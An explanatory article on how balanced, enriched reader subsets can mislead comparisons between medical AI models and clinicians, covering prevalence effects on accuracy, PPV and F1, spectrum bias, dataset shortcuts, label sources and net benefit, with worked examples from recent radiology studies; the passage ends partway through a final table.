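# Comparing a deep learning model with clinicians on balanced reader subsets: how the results can mislead

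## What is a balanced reader subset, and why do researchers use one?

In a reader study, clinicians ("readers") interpret a fixed set of cases whose true diagnoses the researchers already know. Researchers often use these studies to compare a medical AI model with the clinicians whose work it might share or take over. The model and the clinicians are given the same chest radiographs, mammograms or CT scans and answer the same question about each one, such as whether there is a tumour or whether a tube is in the right place. The researchers then count how often each is right.

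Prevalence, the share of cases in a set or population that have the condition, is often 1% or lower where clinicians screen healthy people, so a representative sample would consist almost entirely of negative cases. Researchers therefore tend to use enrichment in reader studies, deliberately including a larger share of positive or difficult cases than occurs in practice. A balanced subset is enriched so that about half of its cases have the condition, and it commonly contains between 100 and 300 cases.

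### The usual design

The study starts with a test set, often of several thousand cases, that was not used to train the model. Each case's true diagnosis comes from a reference standard, which may be a biopsy, a few years of follow-up or the judgment of an expert panel. The model then processes the whole set, which takes so little effort that it hardly matters if 99 cases in 100 are negative.

Clinicians cannot work at that scale, so the researchers draw a subset for them. They typically take all the positives, or a random share of them, and sample about as many negatives. The readers do not see the reference standard, the model's output or one another's answers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this kind of multi-reader multi-case design to makers of detection software for radiology. According to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the version in which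 every reader reads every case gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases.

A recent example is *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), an audit that put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs to a group of AI systems. Most of the systems take an image and a written question together. Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases, 100 with the finding in question and 100 without. The radiologists answered 86% and 82% of these cases correctly, and the systems between 50% and 73%.

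### What the researchers measure

Every yes-or-no call falls into one of four boxes. Here is an invented reader who has worked through 50 positive and 50 negative cases:

| | Condition present (50) | Condition absent (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader says positive | 42 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Reader says negative | 8 false negatives | 45 true negatives |

The basic measures are all ratios of these counts.

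- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the reader calls positive: 42/50, or 84%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the reader calls negative: 45/50, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that are correct: 42/47, or 89%.
- Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct: 87/100. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is also 87% here. The two always agree when exactly half the cases are positive.

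Sensitivity and specificity each use the counts from only one column of the table. If the right-hand column had ten times as many negatives and the same false alarm rate, neither would change. PPV uses the top row, which spans both columns, so it would drop from 89% to 46%. Researchers can therefore choose the relative size of the two columns and still estimate sensitivity and specificity. This relies on two large assumptions, that the cases within each column are typical and that the readers behave as they would have without balancing.

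A reader who says only yes or no has a single operating point, which is one pair of sensitivity and specificity values. A model usually returns a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 minus specificity on the horizontal axis for all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

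Researchers can also plot a curve for readers who rate their suspicion on a scale instead of just answering yes or no. The FDA suggests first recording the decision the clinician would act on, and immediately afterwards a rating consistent with that decision.

Reader studies typically plot the model's ROC curve with each clinician as a dot, and much of their persuasive force comes from these figures. A dot below the curve means that, at some threshold, the model would match that reader's specificity and have higher sensitivity on these cases. In the 2023 paper *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, 33 readers from 12 institutions interpreted 291 scans, and all 33 dots lay below the model's curve for lesion detection.

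### Why half?

Suppose that a condition has a prevalence of 0.8% and the researchers want 50 positive cases. An unselected series would need 50/0.008 = 6,250 cases. In a 2013 breast-screening experiment, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists took about three hours to read 100 mammograms. At that pace, one reader would need about 188 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read 6,250 cases, and a panel of five would need more than 900 hours in total. A balanced subset of 50 positives and 50 negatives would take each reader about three hours.

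The other 6,150 negatives would have added little. Within a sample, the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends only on the number of positives. If a reader's true sensitivity is 80%, then 50 positives give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), about 5.7 percentage points, whether the sample has 50 negatives or 6,200. Reading all 6,200 would give a much more precise estimate of specificity, but that is seldom the limiting factor. Reading 100 consecutive cases would not solve the problem. At 0.8% prevalence, such a run contains 0.8 positives on average, and 45% of the time it contains none, which makes sensitivity impossible to calculate.

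This explains why researchers enrich, though not yet why they go to one half. Take a reader whose sensitivity and specificity both equal p, and a set with P positives and N negatives. The variance of the reader's balanced accuracy is then

p(1 − p)/4 × (1/P + 1/N).

For a fixed total, the bracket is smallest when P = N. With 200 cases, it is 0.020 for an even split, 0.056 for 20 positives and 180 negatives, and 25 times the even-split value for 2 and 198. But a split of 60 and 140 raises the variance by only 19% over an even split, so having a good share of positives matters much more than having exactly 50%.

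An even split between positives and negatives also prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, since any constant answer scores 50%. By contrast, one source that Lotfinia and colleagues used to build their questions contained only radiographs on which the finding was present. Answering yes every time would have scored 100% on those questions, and a language model that received the questions without the images scored 91.8%.

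The number of available positive cases often determines the size of the set. The 2026 study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used all 129 eligible malignant lesions from 2015 to 2020 and an equal number of randomly selected benign cases. The researchers said they did this for precision, and acknowledged that PPV from such a set does not generalise. A 2025 study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, used 17 radiologists and 500 mammograms, half of them malignant, and justified the ratio as "efficient and less burdensome".

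The FDA's guidance uses the same phrase and permits enrichment for this reason. The alternative is a field test, in which clinicians use the software on real patients as they arrive. When prevalence is very low, a field test may have to enrol an impractical number of people, and large prospective trials such as DMIST, the American comparison of digital with film mammography, are expensive. The FDA therefore accepts an enriched retrospective set as a possible substitute for a field test, but adds that enrichment will probably change how the readers perform.

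### A real draw: 377 radiographs out of 4,813

Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, tested whether three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6) could find tubes and lines on chest radiographs and tell whether they were in the right place. A breathing tube that has slipped into the wrong position can kill a patient, but it is an uncommon sight. The researchers took a random 5,000 images from a public collection, and all three models successfully processed 4,813 of them. Of the 1,276 images that showed a breathing tube, 10 had it in an abnormal position, or 0.8%. For feeding tubes the count was 38 of 1,251, or 3.0%. (These percentages refer to images that show the tube in question. Misplaced breathing tubes make up only 0.2% of all 4,813.)

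Two radiologists were to re-read a subset of these 4,813 images. A random subset would have been nearly useless for the question of position, so the researchers divided the images into strata and drew a set number from each. The last column of the table shows what a random draw of 377 images would have contained on average.

| Stratum | Available | Drawn | Expected in a random 377 |
|---|---|---|---|
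| Breathing tube, abnormal position | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Feeding tube, abnormal position | 38 | 38 | 3 |
| Central venous line, abnormal position | 347 | 80 | 27 |
| Breathing tube, normal position | 1,266 | 60 | 99 |
| Feeding tube, normal position | 1,213 | 100 | 95 |
| Central venous line only, normal position | – | 50 | – |
| Swan–Ganz catheter (a line into the lung artery) present | 120 | 40 | 9 |

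Half of the 80 misplaced central lines came from patients with other devices in the chest and half from patients with that line alone. The draws totaled 378, which left 377 different radiographs after the researchers removed the overlap between strata. About a third of the images were chosen for a misplaced device, so this subset is enriched but not strictly balanced. The reasoning is still to include all the rare positives, a portion of the less rare ones, and enough controls to measure false alarms.

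The first row also shows that enrichment can't supply more positive cases than the dataset contains. The draw included every misplaced breathing tube among the 4,813 images, and there were only ten. Gemini flagged six of them (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83%), but it also flagged most of the correctly placed tubes. Claude flagged no breathing tubes as misplaced, so it was 99.2% accurate on the 1,276 images that showed a breathing tube, but its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%.

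On the 377 images, the radiologists outperformed every model on every task. Their lead was statistically significant in 33 of Güzel and colleagues' 42 paired comparisons after correction for multiple testing. In judging whether a breathing tube was present at all, both radiologists reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, against 0.84 for the best model. Both radiologists also co-wrote the paper, which is a weakness, although they were blind to the labels and to the models' answers. They read the images on laptop screens without zoom, so that they saw roughly what the models had received. The three models were general-purpose systems, so we can infer little from these results about software built and approved for this one job.

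### How common such sets are

The best recent figures come from *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review that Zhao, Packer and colleagues at Oxford published in November 2025. It covers 34 reader studies of cancer on chest radiographs, CT and MRI. The studies had a median of 5.5 readers and 159.5 images, and the mean share of cancer cases was 49.3%.

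The studies varied widely around that mean, with a standard deviation of 20.9 percentage points. At least six of the 34 used sets that were exactly half positive, including one of oesophageal cancer (25 positive and 25 negative cases), one of prostate cancer (100 and 100) and one of lung nodules (150 and 150). Several others came within a few cases of an even split. But one study of endometrial cancer had 64 positives among 622 patients, and in another, of lung cancer on chest radiographs, three quarters of the images were positive. Nearly all of these sets had a far higher share of cancers than radiologists see in screening.

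All 34 studies compared radiologists with and without AI assistance, as did the 47 breast-imaging studies that *AI in breast imaging* (Lu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed. This design tests whether the software helps clinicians, and usually has the same clinicians read the same cases twice, often some weeks apart. Zhao and colleagues excluded studies that compared a model alone with clinicians, though they noted that most accuracy studies in radiology make that comparison. Their figures are therefore good evidence of how researchers in this field assemble cases and readers, but only indirect evidence of the size of studies that compare a model with clinicians.

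The make-up of the set also affects the two questions differently. If a half-positive set makes radiologists more suspicious than usual, it can do so both when they read alone and when they read with the software, so some of the distortion may cancel when the two are compared. A model on its own, at a fixed threshold, classifies an image the same way whatever other images are in the set, so any change in the clinicians' behaviour directly changes the measured difference between them and the model.

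## How does the choice of cases affect the comparison?

Balancing a set fixes only the ratio of positives to negatives. In a set with 100 of each, the positives could be large tumours or barely visible ones, and the negatives could be healthy volunteers or patients with harmless cysts that look like cancer. This range of severity, subtlety and look-alike conditions is called the case mix. Changing it can substantially change sensitivity, specificity and AUC, even when the skill of the reader and the model stays the same. Spectrum bias is the error that results when the case mix in a study differs from the case mix in the clinic.

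### Hard and easy negatives

Suppose that a radiologist is right on 60% of hard negatives, such as benign lumps that resemble cancer, and on 100% of easy ones. If h is the share of negatives that are hard, then

specificity = 0.6h + 1.0(1 − h) = 1 − 0.4h.

This radiologist has a specificity of 80% on a test set whose negatives are half hard and half easy, and 98% in a population where 5% of the negatives are hard. The false alarm rate is ten times as high on the test set, although the radiologist's skill is the same.

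If the model found the same cases hard to the same degree, both scores would shift together and the ranking would survive. But take an invented model that is right on 85% of the hard negatives and 95% of the easy ones:

| | Hard negatives | Easy negatives | Test set, half hard | Population, 5% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 60% | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| Model | 85% | 95% | 90% | 94.5% |

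The model raises half as many false alarms as the radiologist in the test, but almost three times as many in the population (55 per 1,000 healthy people, against 20). Their false alarm rates are equal when one sixth of the negatives are hard (h = 1/6), so the model has higher specificity in any test set with a larger share of hard negatives.

AUC also depends on the share of hard negatives, because it is a weighted average of the AUC against hard negatives and the AUC against easy ones. A model with an AUC of 0.75 against hard negatives and 0.99 against easy ones has an overall AUC of 0.87 when half the negatives are hard and 0.98 when 5% are. In VIPER, an American mammography reader study, readers' AUC fell when all the negatives were suspicious cases. Sensitivity similarly depends on the share of subtle cases among the positives.

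How far the ranking can shift depends on whether people and models struggle with the same cases. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) studied this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, using Spain's entrance examinations for specialty training in four health professions. Across 828 questions, the share of human candidates who answered correctly had a correlation of 0.40 with the share of 12 model configurations that did. A simulation with a single scale of difficulty for both, on which the models were simply better, predicted 0.63. The figure itself doesn't carry over from multiple-choice questions to scans, but it makes it risky to assume that a set that is hard for radiologists is about as hard for a model.

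### Random draws and hand-picked cases

Drawing cases at random within each class is the most neutral choice. Hard cases then appear among the positives and the negatives at their natural rates, so on average the selection favors neither the model nor the clinicians.

A random sample still reflects the archive it comes from. In the 2026 breast ultrasound study, for example, the randomly chosen benign cases are a harder group than women with nothing on the scan. A random sample also contains few hard cases when they are rare. If 5% of negatives are hard, a sample of 100 negatives contains five hard ones on average and usually between one and ten, which is too few to measure how well anyone reads them. Researchers interested in hard cases can oversample them and record each case's sampling weight, the number of cases it represents in the full population, to correct for the oversampling afterwards.

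Hand-picking is harder to correct for, since nobody knows what population the chosen cases represent. It also tends to favour people who resemble the pickers. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a deliberately hard benchmark by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) at Ashoka University in India, shows how. Radiologists and residents at several institutions contributed difficult cases, and two board-certified radiologists chose 50 of them. These two kept complex cases of a kind they had both seen within the past five years, and only if the image alone pointed to a single unambiguous diagnosis. They left out cases with a broad range of possible diagnoses and cases that needed a second type of scan to diagnose.

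These rules select for images that are difficult but that an experienced radiologist can solve. Four board-certified radiologists scored 83%, and four trainees scored 45%. Of five general-purpose models, GPT-5 scored highest at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, o3 at 23%, Grok-4 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. The set has no negatives and asks for a named diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct one, so the scores are not comparable with accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no set. Because every case is hard, the scores are also a poor guide to an ordinary day's work, in which models and radiologists might be much closer. Datta and colleagues describe the set as deliberately spectrum-biased.

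In November 2025, the same group updated its earlier scores by rerunning the 50 cases in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through the programming interface, making it the first model to score above the trainees on these cases.

In 2026 the group released a second version with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the main score now combines accuracy with confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On raw accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Anthropic, OpenAI and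 Google have since released newer models.

Gemini 3 Pro was tested on both versions. It trailed the radiologists by at least 26 percentage points on the original 50 cases, but only slightly on the 200 cases of the second version. The new response rules may explain some of the difference, since a radiologist who answers "I don't know" gives up a chance of guessing right, and the different panel may explain some too. But the model clearly doesn't trail radiologists in general by a fixed amount that any set of hard cases would show.

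### Clear cases against healthy controls

The easiest way to assemble a balanced set is to combine patients with confirmed disease and a separate group of healthy people. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. It tends to leave out patients with early disease and patients who have the same symptoms from another cause, and a diagnostic test makes most of its mistakes on these patients.

The best-known measurement of the damage is much older than modern medical AI. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. They summarised each test's accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio,

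[sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity/(1 − specificity)],

and then compared studies that had a given design flaw with studies that did not. The ratio of the two odds ratios is the relative diagnostic odds ratio, and a value above 1 means that the flawed studies make tests look better. For case-control designs it was 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5.

For example, a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Multiplying this by 3 gives 48, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%.

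In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), Rutjes and colleagues repeated the analysis on more studies and separately estimated the effect of the most extreme version of the design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls. The estimated ratio was 4.9, enough to turn the same 80% into 90%. But the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are also compatible with no inflation. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, points out that the ratio can also miss a flaw that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, because the two effects can cancel and leave the ratio near 1.

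The size of the effect also depends on the test. Presepsin is a blood marker for sepsis, and the meta-analysis *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* gives a pooled AUC of 0.90 for trials with healthy people among the controls and 0.85 for trials in which every control had a similar inflammation without infection. There were only ten trials, and the reviewers did not test the difference for significance. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found little change when the reviewers left out four studies with obvious control groups. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. That is plausible for a test that detects the DNA of one bacterium, since another disease of the spine should not trigger it. Reading an image is more like measuring presepsin, because many harmless things look a bit like the target.

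None of this evidence comes from a comparison between a model and a clinician. An easy set usually raises the measured performance of both and narrows the gap between them. Suppose radiologists find 20 percentage points more of the subtle cancers than a model does, and both find all the obvious ones. If 10% of the positives are subtle, the measured difference in sensitivity is 2 points, which is too small to detect with 100 positives. Easy cases therefore favour whichever side is weaker, and they particularly help a researcher who hopes to conclude that a model is "comparable to experts".

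### Look-alikes and uncertain cases

Filling the negative half with difficult look-alikes avoids that problem but can create another if the look-alikes are the clinic's own false alarms, as they usually are. Suppose radiologists screen 1,000 healthy women and send 100 of them for a biopsy, a specificity of 90%. If the researchers accept only a biopsy as proof that a case is negative, all their negatives come from those 100 women, and on these the original radiologists' specificity is zero. New readers will not repeat every mistake, but they learned to worry about the same signs, so their specificity will probably look much lower than it is at work. A model trained on biopsy results, by contrast, has been trained specifically to distinguish cancers from these false alarms.

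Requiring a biopsy also skews the positive cases, but in the clinicians' favour, because most biopsied cancers are ones that a clinician noticed. Together, these effects raise the readers' sensitivity and lower their specificity compared with practice, which moves their points up and to the right on the ROC plot.

Researchers also often drop cases whose true diagnosis they can't establish. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) counted an exam as cancer if a biopsy found a malignancy within 12 months, and as non-cancer if two years of follow-up showed nothing suspicious and there was no later biopsy. They labelled the rest "unknown" and excluded them from training and testing. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but the unknowns include women who later had a suspicious finding or a biopsy, and their exams are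 likely to be harder than average. Removing them raises the scores of both the model and the radiologists. It may raise the model's more, because the model was trained on cases filtered the same way, while radiologists get no credit for handling doubtful cases well.

Keeping doubtful cases can also distort the comparison. Lotfinia and colleagues could not find enough chest radiographs with reports that clearly ruled out fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema), so 13 of the 100 negatives in their balanced set are images labelled "uncertain". A radiologist who sees oedema on one of these images, perhaps correctly, is scored as giving a false positive.

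### Choosing cases by who got them right

The same audit of chest-radiograph models, from June 2026, contains a rare comparison of two ways to choose cases. For the balanced set of 200, Lotfinia and colleagues drew positives at random within each of eight findings, without regard to any model's answers, and drew negatives for the same findings. They also built a set of 80 positive cases based on the answers of four models that take images. Of these cases, 40 had been answered correctly by at least three of the models, 28 by at most one, and 12 by exactly two.

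Three radiologists read the 80 cases, and two of them also read the balanced set. Every answer the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B gave was yes, whatever the image showed.

| | Balanced set: accuracy (200 cases) | Balanced set: sensitivity (100 positives) | Selected set: sensitivity (80 positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 8 years' experience | 86% | 86% | 74% |
| Radiologist, 10 years' experience | 82% | 90% | 59% |
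| Radiologist, 6 years' experience | – | – | 81% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | about 50% | 100% | 100% |

Both radiologists beat every system on the balanced set, but on the selected set LLaVA-Med-7B beat all three radiologists. A language model given only the text of the questions scored 84%, compared with 76% for the radiologists' majority vote, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both scores reflect the lack of negatives in the selected set. On the balanced set, even the systems that used the image wrongly answered yes on 40% to 49% of the negatives.

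The radiologists' own drop is a separate matter, because the last two columns both use positives only. Sensitivity fell by 12 points for one reader and 31 for the other, although nobody selected the cases based on the readers' answers. Cases the models got wrong seem to have been harder for people as well. Another possible explanation is that selecting for model errors also selects mislabeled cases, on which a good reader and a good model will both be scored as wrong.

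The score on such a set is almost meaningless for the four models used to select the cases. The counts of 40, 12 and 28 alone guarantee that the models' average accuracy lies between 45% and 66%, however good they are. If the researchers had kept only the cases that most of the models got right, the average would have been at least 75%. Lotfinia and colleagues treat the 80-case set as a secondary analysis.

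Selecting cases by the original clinician's answer works the same way. If the only cancers in the set are ones that the clinic's radiologists detected, their sensitivity is 100% by construction, and the model can't show that it finds cancers they missed. If the only cancers are ones they missed, their sensitivity is zero and nearly any model will do better. The sensitivity of new readers falls somewhere between these extremes, because some of the original misses were bad luck and others were hard to see. A set of missed cancers can still help test whether a model might catch some of them, as long as nobody reports the result as the model's advantage over radiologists in general.

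### Positives and negatives from different places

Positive cases are scarce, so researchers may take them from a cancer centre or a public collection and take the negatives from an ordinary screening clinic. The two sources will differ in scanner, image processing, patient age and the small text markers on the film. A model can learn these differences and use them to guess the diagnosis. Clinicians are unlikely to do so, since they look for disease and get no feedback on which scanner goes with a positive answer. The comparison therefore favours the model, but this advantage will vanish in any clinic that scans sick and healthy people on the same machine.

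Tsue and colleagues measured the effect in mammography. They trained a model on exams from a St Louis hospital and a British collection, and tested it on new exams from both. Cancer prevalence was 0.9% in the American test exams, which is the natural rate, and 31.4% in the British collection, which was enriched with cancer cases. The model's AUC was 0.838 on the American exams, 0.892 on the British exams and 0.945 on both sets combined.

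A pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC of either part because AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer, and pooling creates pairs that mix the two sources. The pooled set has 692 cancers, of which 590 are British, and 12,781 non-cancers, of which 11,491 are American. In 77% of the possible pairs, the cancer is therefore British and the non-cancer is American. The model can rank such a pair correctly just by giving British images higher scores, and it did give them higher scores, for healthy women as well as for women with cancer. Tsue and colleagues trained a separate network to tell the two sources apart, and it achieved an AUC of 0.954.

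They found other shortcuts of this type. A model given only the text markers, with all the breast tissue removed, still predicted cancer in the American images with an AUC of 0.691, because cancer was about twice as common in images without markers. Combining screening exams with diagnostic exams, which doctors order when they already suspect something, gave an AUC of 0.903, compared with about 0.86 for each type alone.

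When the researchers sampled cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries during training, the AUC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British ones, but the pooled figure fell to 0.920. The model had improved in each country but looked worse overall. For testing, they recommend reporting results separately for each source and using the same proportion of cancers in each. A balanced subset that is half positive overall can still have very different proportions of cancers in each source. In an extreme case recounted by Tsue and colleagues, DeGrave's team showed in 2021 that some models for detecting Covid-19 on chest radiographs were detecting which dataset an image came from, because all the positives came from one source and all the negatives from another.

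Milder versions of this problem are easy to overlook. In the balanced set of Lotfinia and colleagues, all the radiographs come from one family of datasets, but 83 of the 100 positives and only 64 of the 100 negatives were taken from front to back, a view that hospitals mostly use for patients too ill to leave their beds. Calling every front-to-back image positive and every other image negative would give 59.5% accuracy without using any information about the lungs. The radiologists still beat every model, so any help the models got from this difference was not enough to put them ahead.

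### Labels from the same source as the training labels

A test also favours the model when its reference standard comes from the same process that labelled the model's training data. Large collections of chest radiographs usually get their labels from software that scans radiologists' written reports for mentions of each finding. Suppose the software mislabels 10% of cases in a consistent way, for instance by missing any finding that the report calls "unchanged". A radiologist who reads every image perfectly will score 90%. A model trained on thousands of such labels can learn to reproduce the software's errors as well as to recognise the findings, and may therefore score above 90%.

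Lotfinia and colleagues used labels from an automated labeller in their question set. One of the systems they tested, a simple classifier on top of a radiology image encoder, had learned from labels in the collection that the questions came from, and the MedGemma models had trained on that collection's radiographs and reports. On the balanced set, the two radiologists disagreed with the labels in 14% and 18% of cases, and with each other in 19%. Some of what counts as radiologist error may therefore be labelling error. Since the radiologists still did better than the systems, correcting the labels would more likely widen their lead than reverse it.

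Some test images had also been in the classifier's training data, which could have inflated its score directly, but this seems to have had little effect. On the questions where every finding was present, the classifier scored 96.4% on images it had trained on and 93.5% on the others. Models that had no such exposure to this split showed even larger differences between the same two groups. On the mixed questions, the classifier's balanced accuracy was lower on the images it had trained on (61.9%) than on the others (66.9%).

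A biopsy or long follow-up gives a reference standard that is independent of both the readers and the labelling software. Many studies, though, use biopsy for cases that looked suspicious and follow-up for the rest. Lijmer and colleagues found that diagnostic studies that used different reference tests for positive and negative results overestimated accuracy, with a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.3). When the people applying the reference test knew the result of the test under study, the ratio was 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9). An expert panel that could see the model's output while deciding the correct diagnosis would have the same problem.

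## What do accuracy and predictive value measured at 50% prevalence mean at 1%?

Even if every case in a balanced subset is typical of its kind, some results depend on the fact that half the cases are positive. The size of this effect is simple arithmetic when the sensitivity and specificity of both the model and the clinician stay fixed. (Real clinicians also change how they read when prevalence changes, which comes on top of the arithmetic.)

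### The same two readers at 50% and 1%

Take an invented model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and an invented clinician with 75% and 98%. The clinician misses more cases but seldom raises a false alarm. Write π for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Among all the people examined, a share π × Se are true positives and a share (1 − π)(1 − Sp) are false positives, so

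accuracy = π × Se + (1 − π) × Sp

PPV = π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)]

F1 = 2π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) + π].

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, and it is popular in machine learning because it ignores true negatives, which are plentiful and easy to get right. Here are the results for 10,000 people at each prevalence:

| | Model, 50% | Clinician, 50% | Model, 1% | Clinician, 1% |
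|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 4,500 of 5,000 | 3,750 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| False alarms | 500 | 100 | 990 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86.5% | 90% | 97.8% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 90% | 97.4% | 8.3% | 27.5% |

The model has higher accuracy and F1 than the clinician in the balanced set, but lower values of both at 1% prevalence. At 1%, it finds 15 more cases than the clinician but also produces 792 more false positives.

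Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Performance metrics in machine learning*), so it is higher for the model at 50% prevalence and for the clinician at 1%. In a balanced set the two count equally, and the model's 15-point lead in sensitivity outweighs its 8-point deficit in specificity. At 1% prevalence, specificity has 99% of the weight. The two accuracies are equal at a prevalence of 34.8% and the two F1 scores at 27.5%, so on a test set with 30% positives the clinician would have the higher accuracy and the model the higher F1. For this reason, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn against directly comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences.

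PPV behaves differently. It is easiest to see in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p):

odds of a positive call being correct = π/(1 − π) × Se/(1 − Sp).

The last factor, the positive likelihood ratio, is 9 for the model and 37.5 for the clinician whatever the prevalence, so the clinician's PPV is higher in the balanced set too. The model's positive calls are wrong one time in ten in the balanced set, which few people would worry about, but 11 times in 12 at 1% prevalence.

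The 2025 competition RARE25 shows the same drop with real systems. Eleven teams built software to spot early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that doctors monitor with regular endoscopies. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning system had an AUC of 0.920. At the threshold where it caught 90% of the cancers, its PPV was 32% on the full test set, in which 12% of the images were positive. When the organisers resampled the set to one positive per 100 negatives, the PPV was 3.5%. The odds formula gives a PPV of about 77% for the same system on a balanced subset.

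### Why AUC stays the same

AUC doesn't depend on the sizes of the two groups, because it is calculated by comparing one positive case with one negative case at a time. Baygin and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 simulated positives and 100 simulated negatives. They repeated every negative score 99 times, which reduced the prevalence from 50% to 1%. The AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision, which summarises PPV across all thresholds, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

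Copying the negatives also left the case mix unchanged, and AUC does depend on that.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence either, so it is still 90% for the model and 86.5% for the clinician at 1%. But a clinic with few positive patients can't tell from balanced accuracy which of the two to prefer.

### How many false alarms is one extra case worth?

The clinician's higher accuracy at 1% prevalence doesn't settle whether the clinician or the model is better either. Someone who calls everybody healthy would be 99% accurate, which is higher than both. Accuracy gives the same weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm, although almost nobody thinks they are equally bad.

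Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two hypothetical tests for a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to cure with a mild treatment. One test has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and the other has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Both would be 72.5% accurate on a balanced set. At 20% prevalence, the specific test is 86% accurate and the sensitive test 59%, but the sensitive test is the better choice for this disease.

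Net benefit is a measure that includes the missing value judgment. It subtracts false positives from true positives after converting them at an exchange rate. Let R be the largest number of false alarms that a doctor or patient would accept in order to find one more case. Then

net benefit = π × Se − (1 − π)(1 − Sp)/R.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain how to find R by asking a urologist how many men they would biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. A urologist who answers ten accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so R = 9, and would biopsy any man whose risk is at least 10%. In general, this threshold probability is 1/(1 + R).

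In one example, 25 of 100 men have an aggressive cancer. Biopsying everyone finds all 25 but leads to 75 unnecessary biopsies, while biopsying only the men with a positive blood marker finds 22 and leads to 50. For a urologist who would do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer (R = 9), the net benefit is 16.7 cancers per 100 men for biopsying everyone and 16.4 for using the marker. A urologist who would do only five (R = 4) should use the marker, because its net benefit is 9.5, compared with 6.3 for biopsying everyone.

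For the invented model and clinician, the model has the higher net benefit when

π × (0.90 − 0.75) > (1 − π) × (0.10 − 0.02)/R,

which rearranges to

R > (1 − π)/π × 0.08/0.15.

At 1% prevalence the right-hand side is 99 × 0.533, or about 53, which is the 792 extra false alarms divided by the 15 extra cases. Choosing the model then means accepting about 53 false alarms for each extra case found, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that is acceptable. In the balanced set the right-hand side is about 0.5, so choosing the model requires only that a missed case be at least half as bad as a false alarm, which is almost certainly true for a serious disease.

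Accuracy and balanced accuracy each imply a value of R, the number of false positives that count as much as one missed case. Accuracy sets R to 1 at every prevalence. Balanced accuracy sets it to the number of negatives per positive, which is 99 at 1% prevalence, so it still favours the model. Neither value comes from asking people how many false positives they would accept to avoid one missed case.

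Calling everybody positive or nobody positive is also an option, and for some values of R it is the best one. At 1% prevalence, the choices are:

| False alarms acceptable per extra case (R) | Highest net benefit |
|---|---|
| Below 2.6 | Call nobody positive |
| 2.6 to 53 | Clinician |
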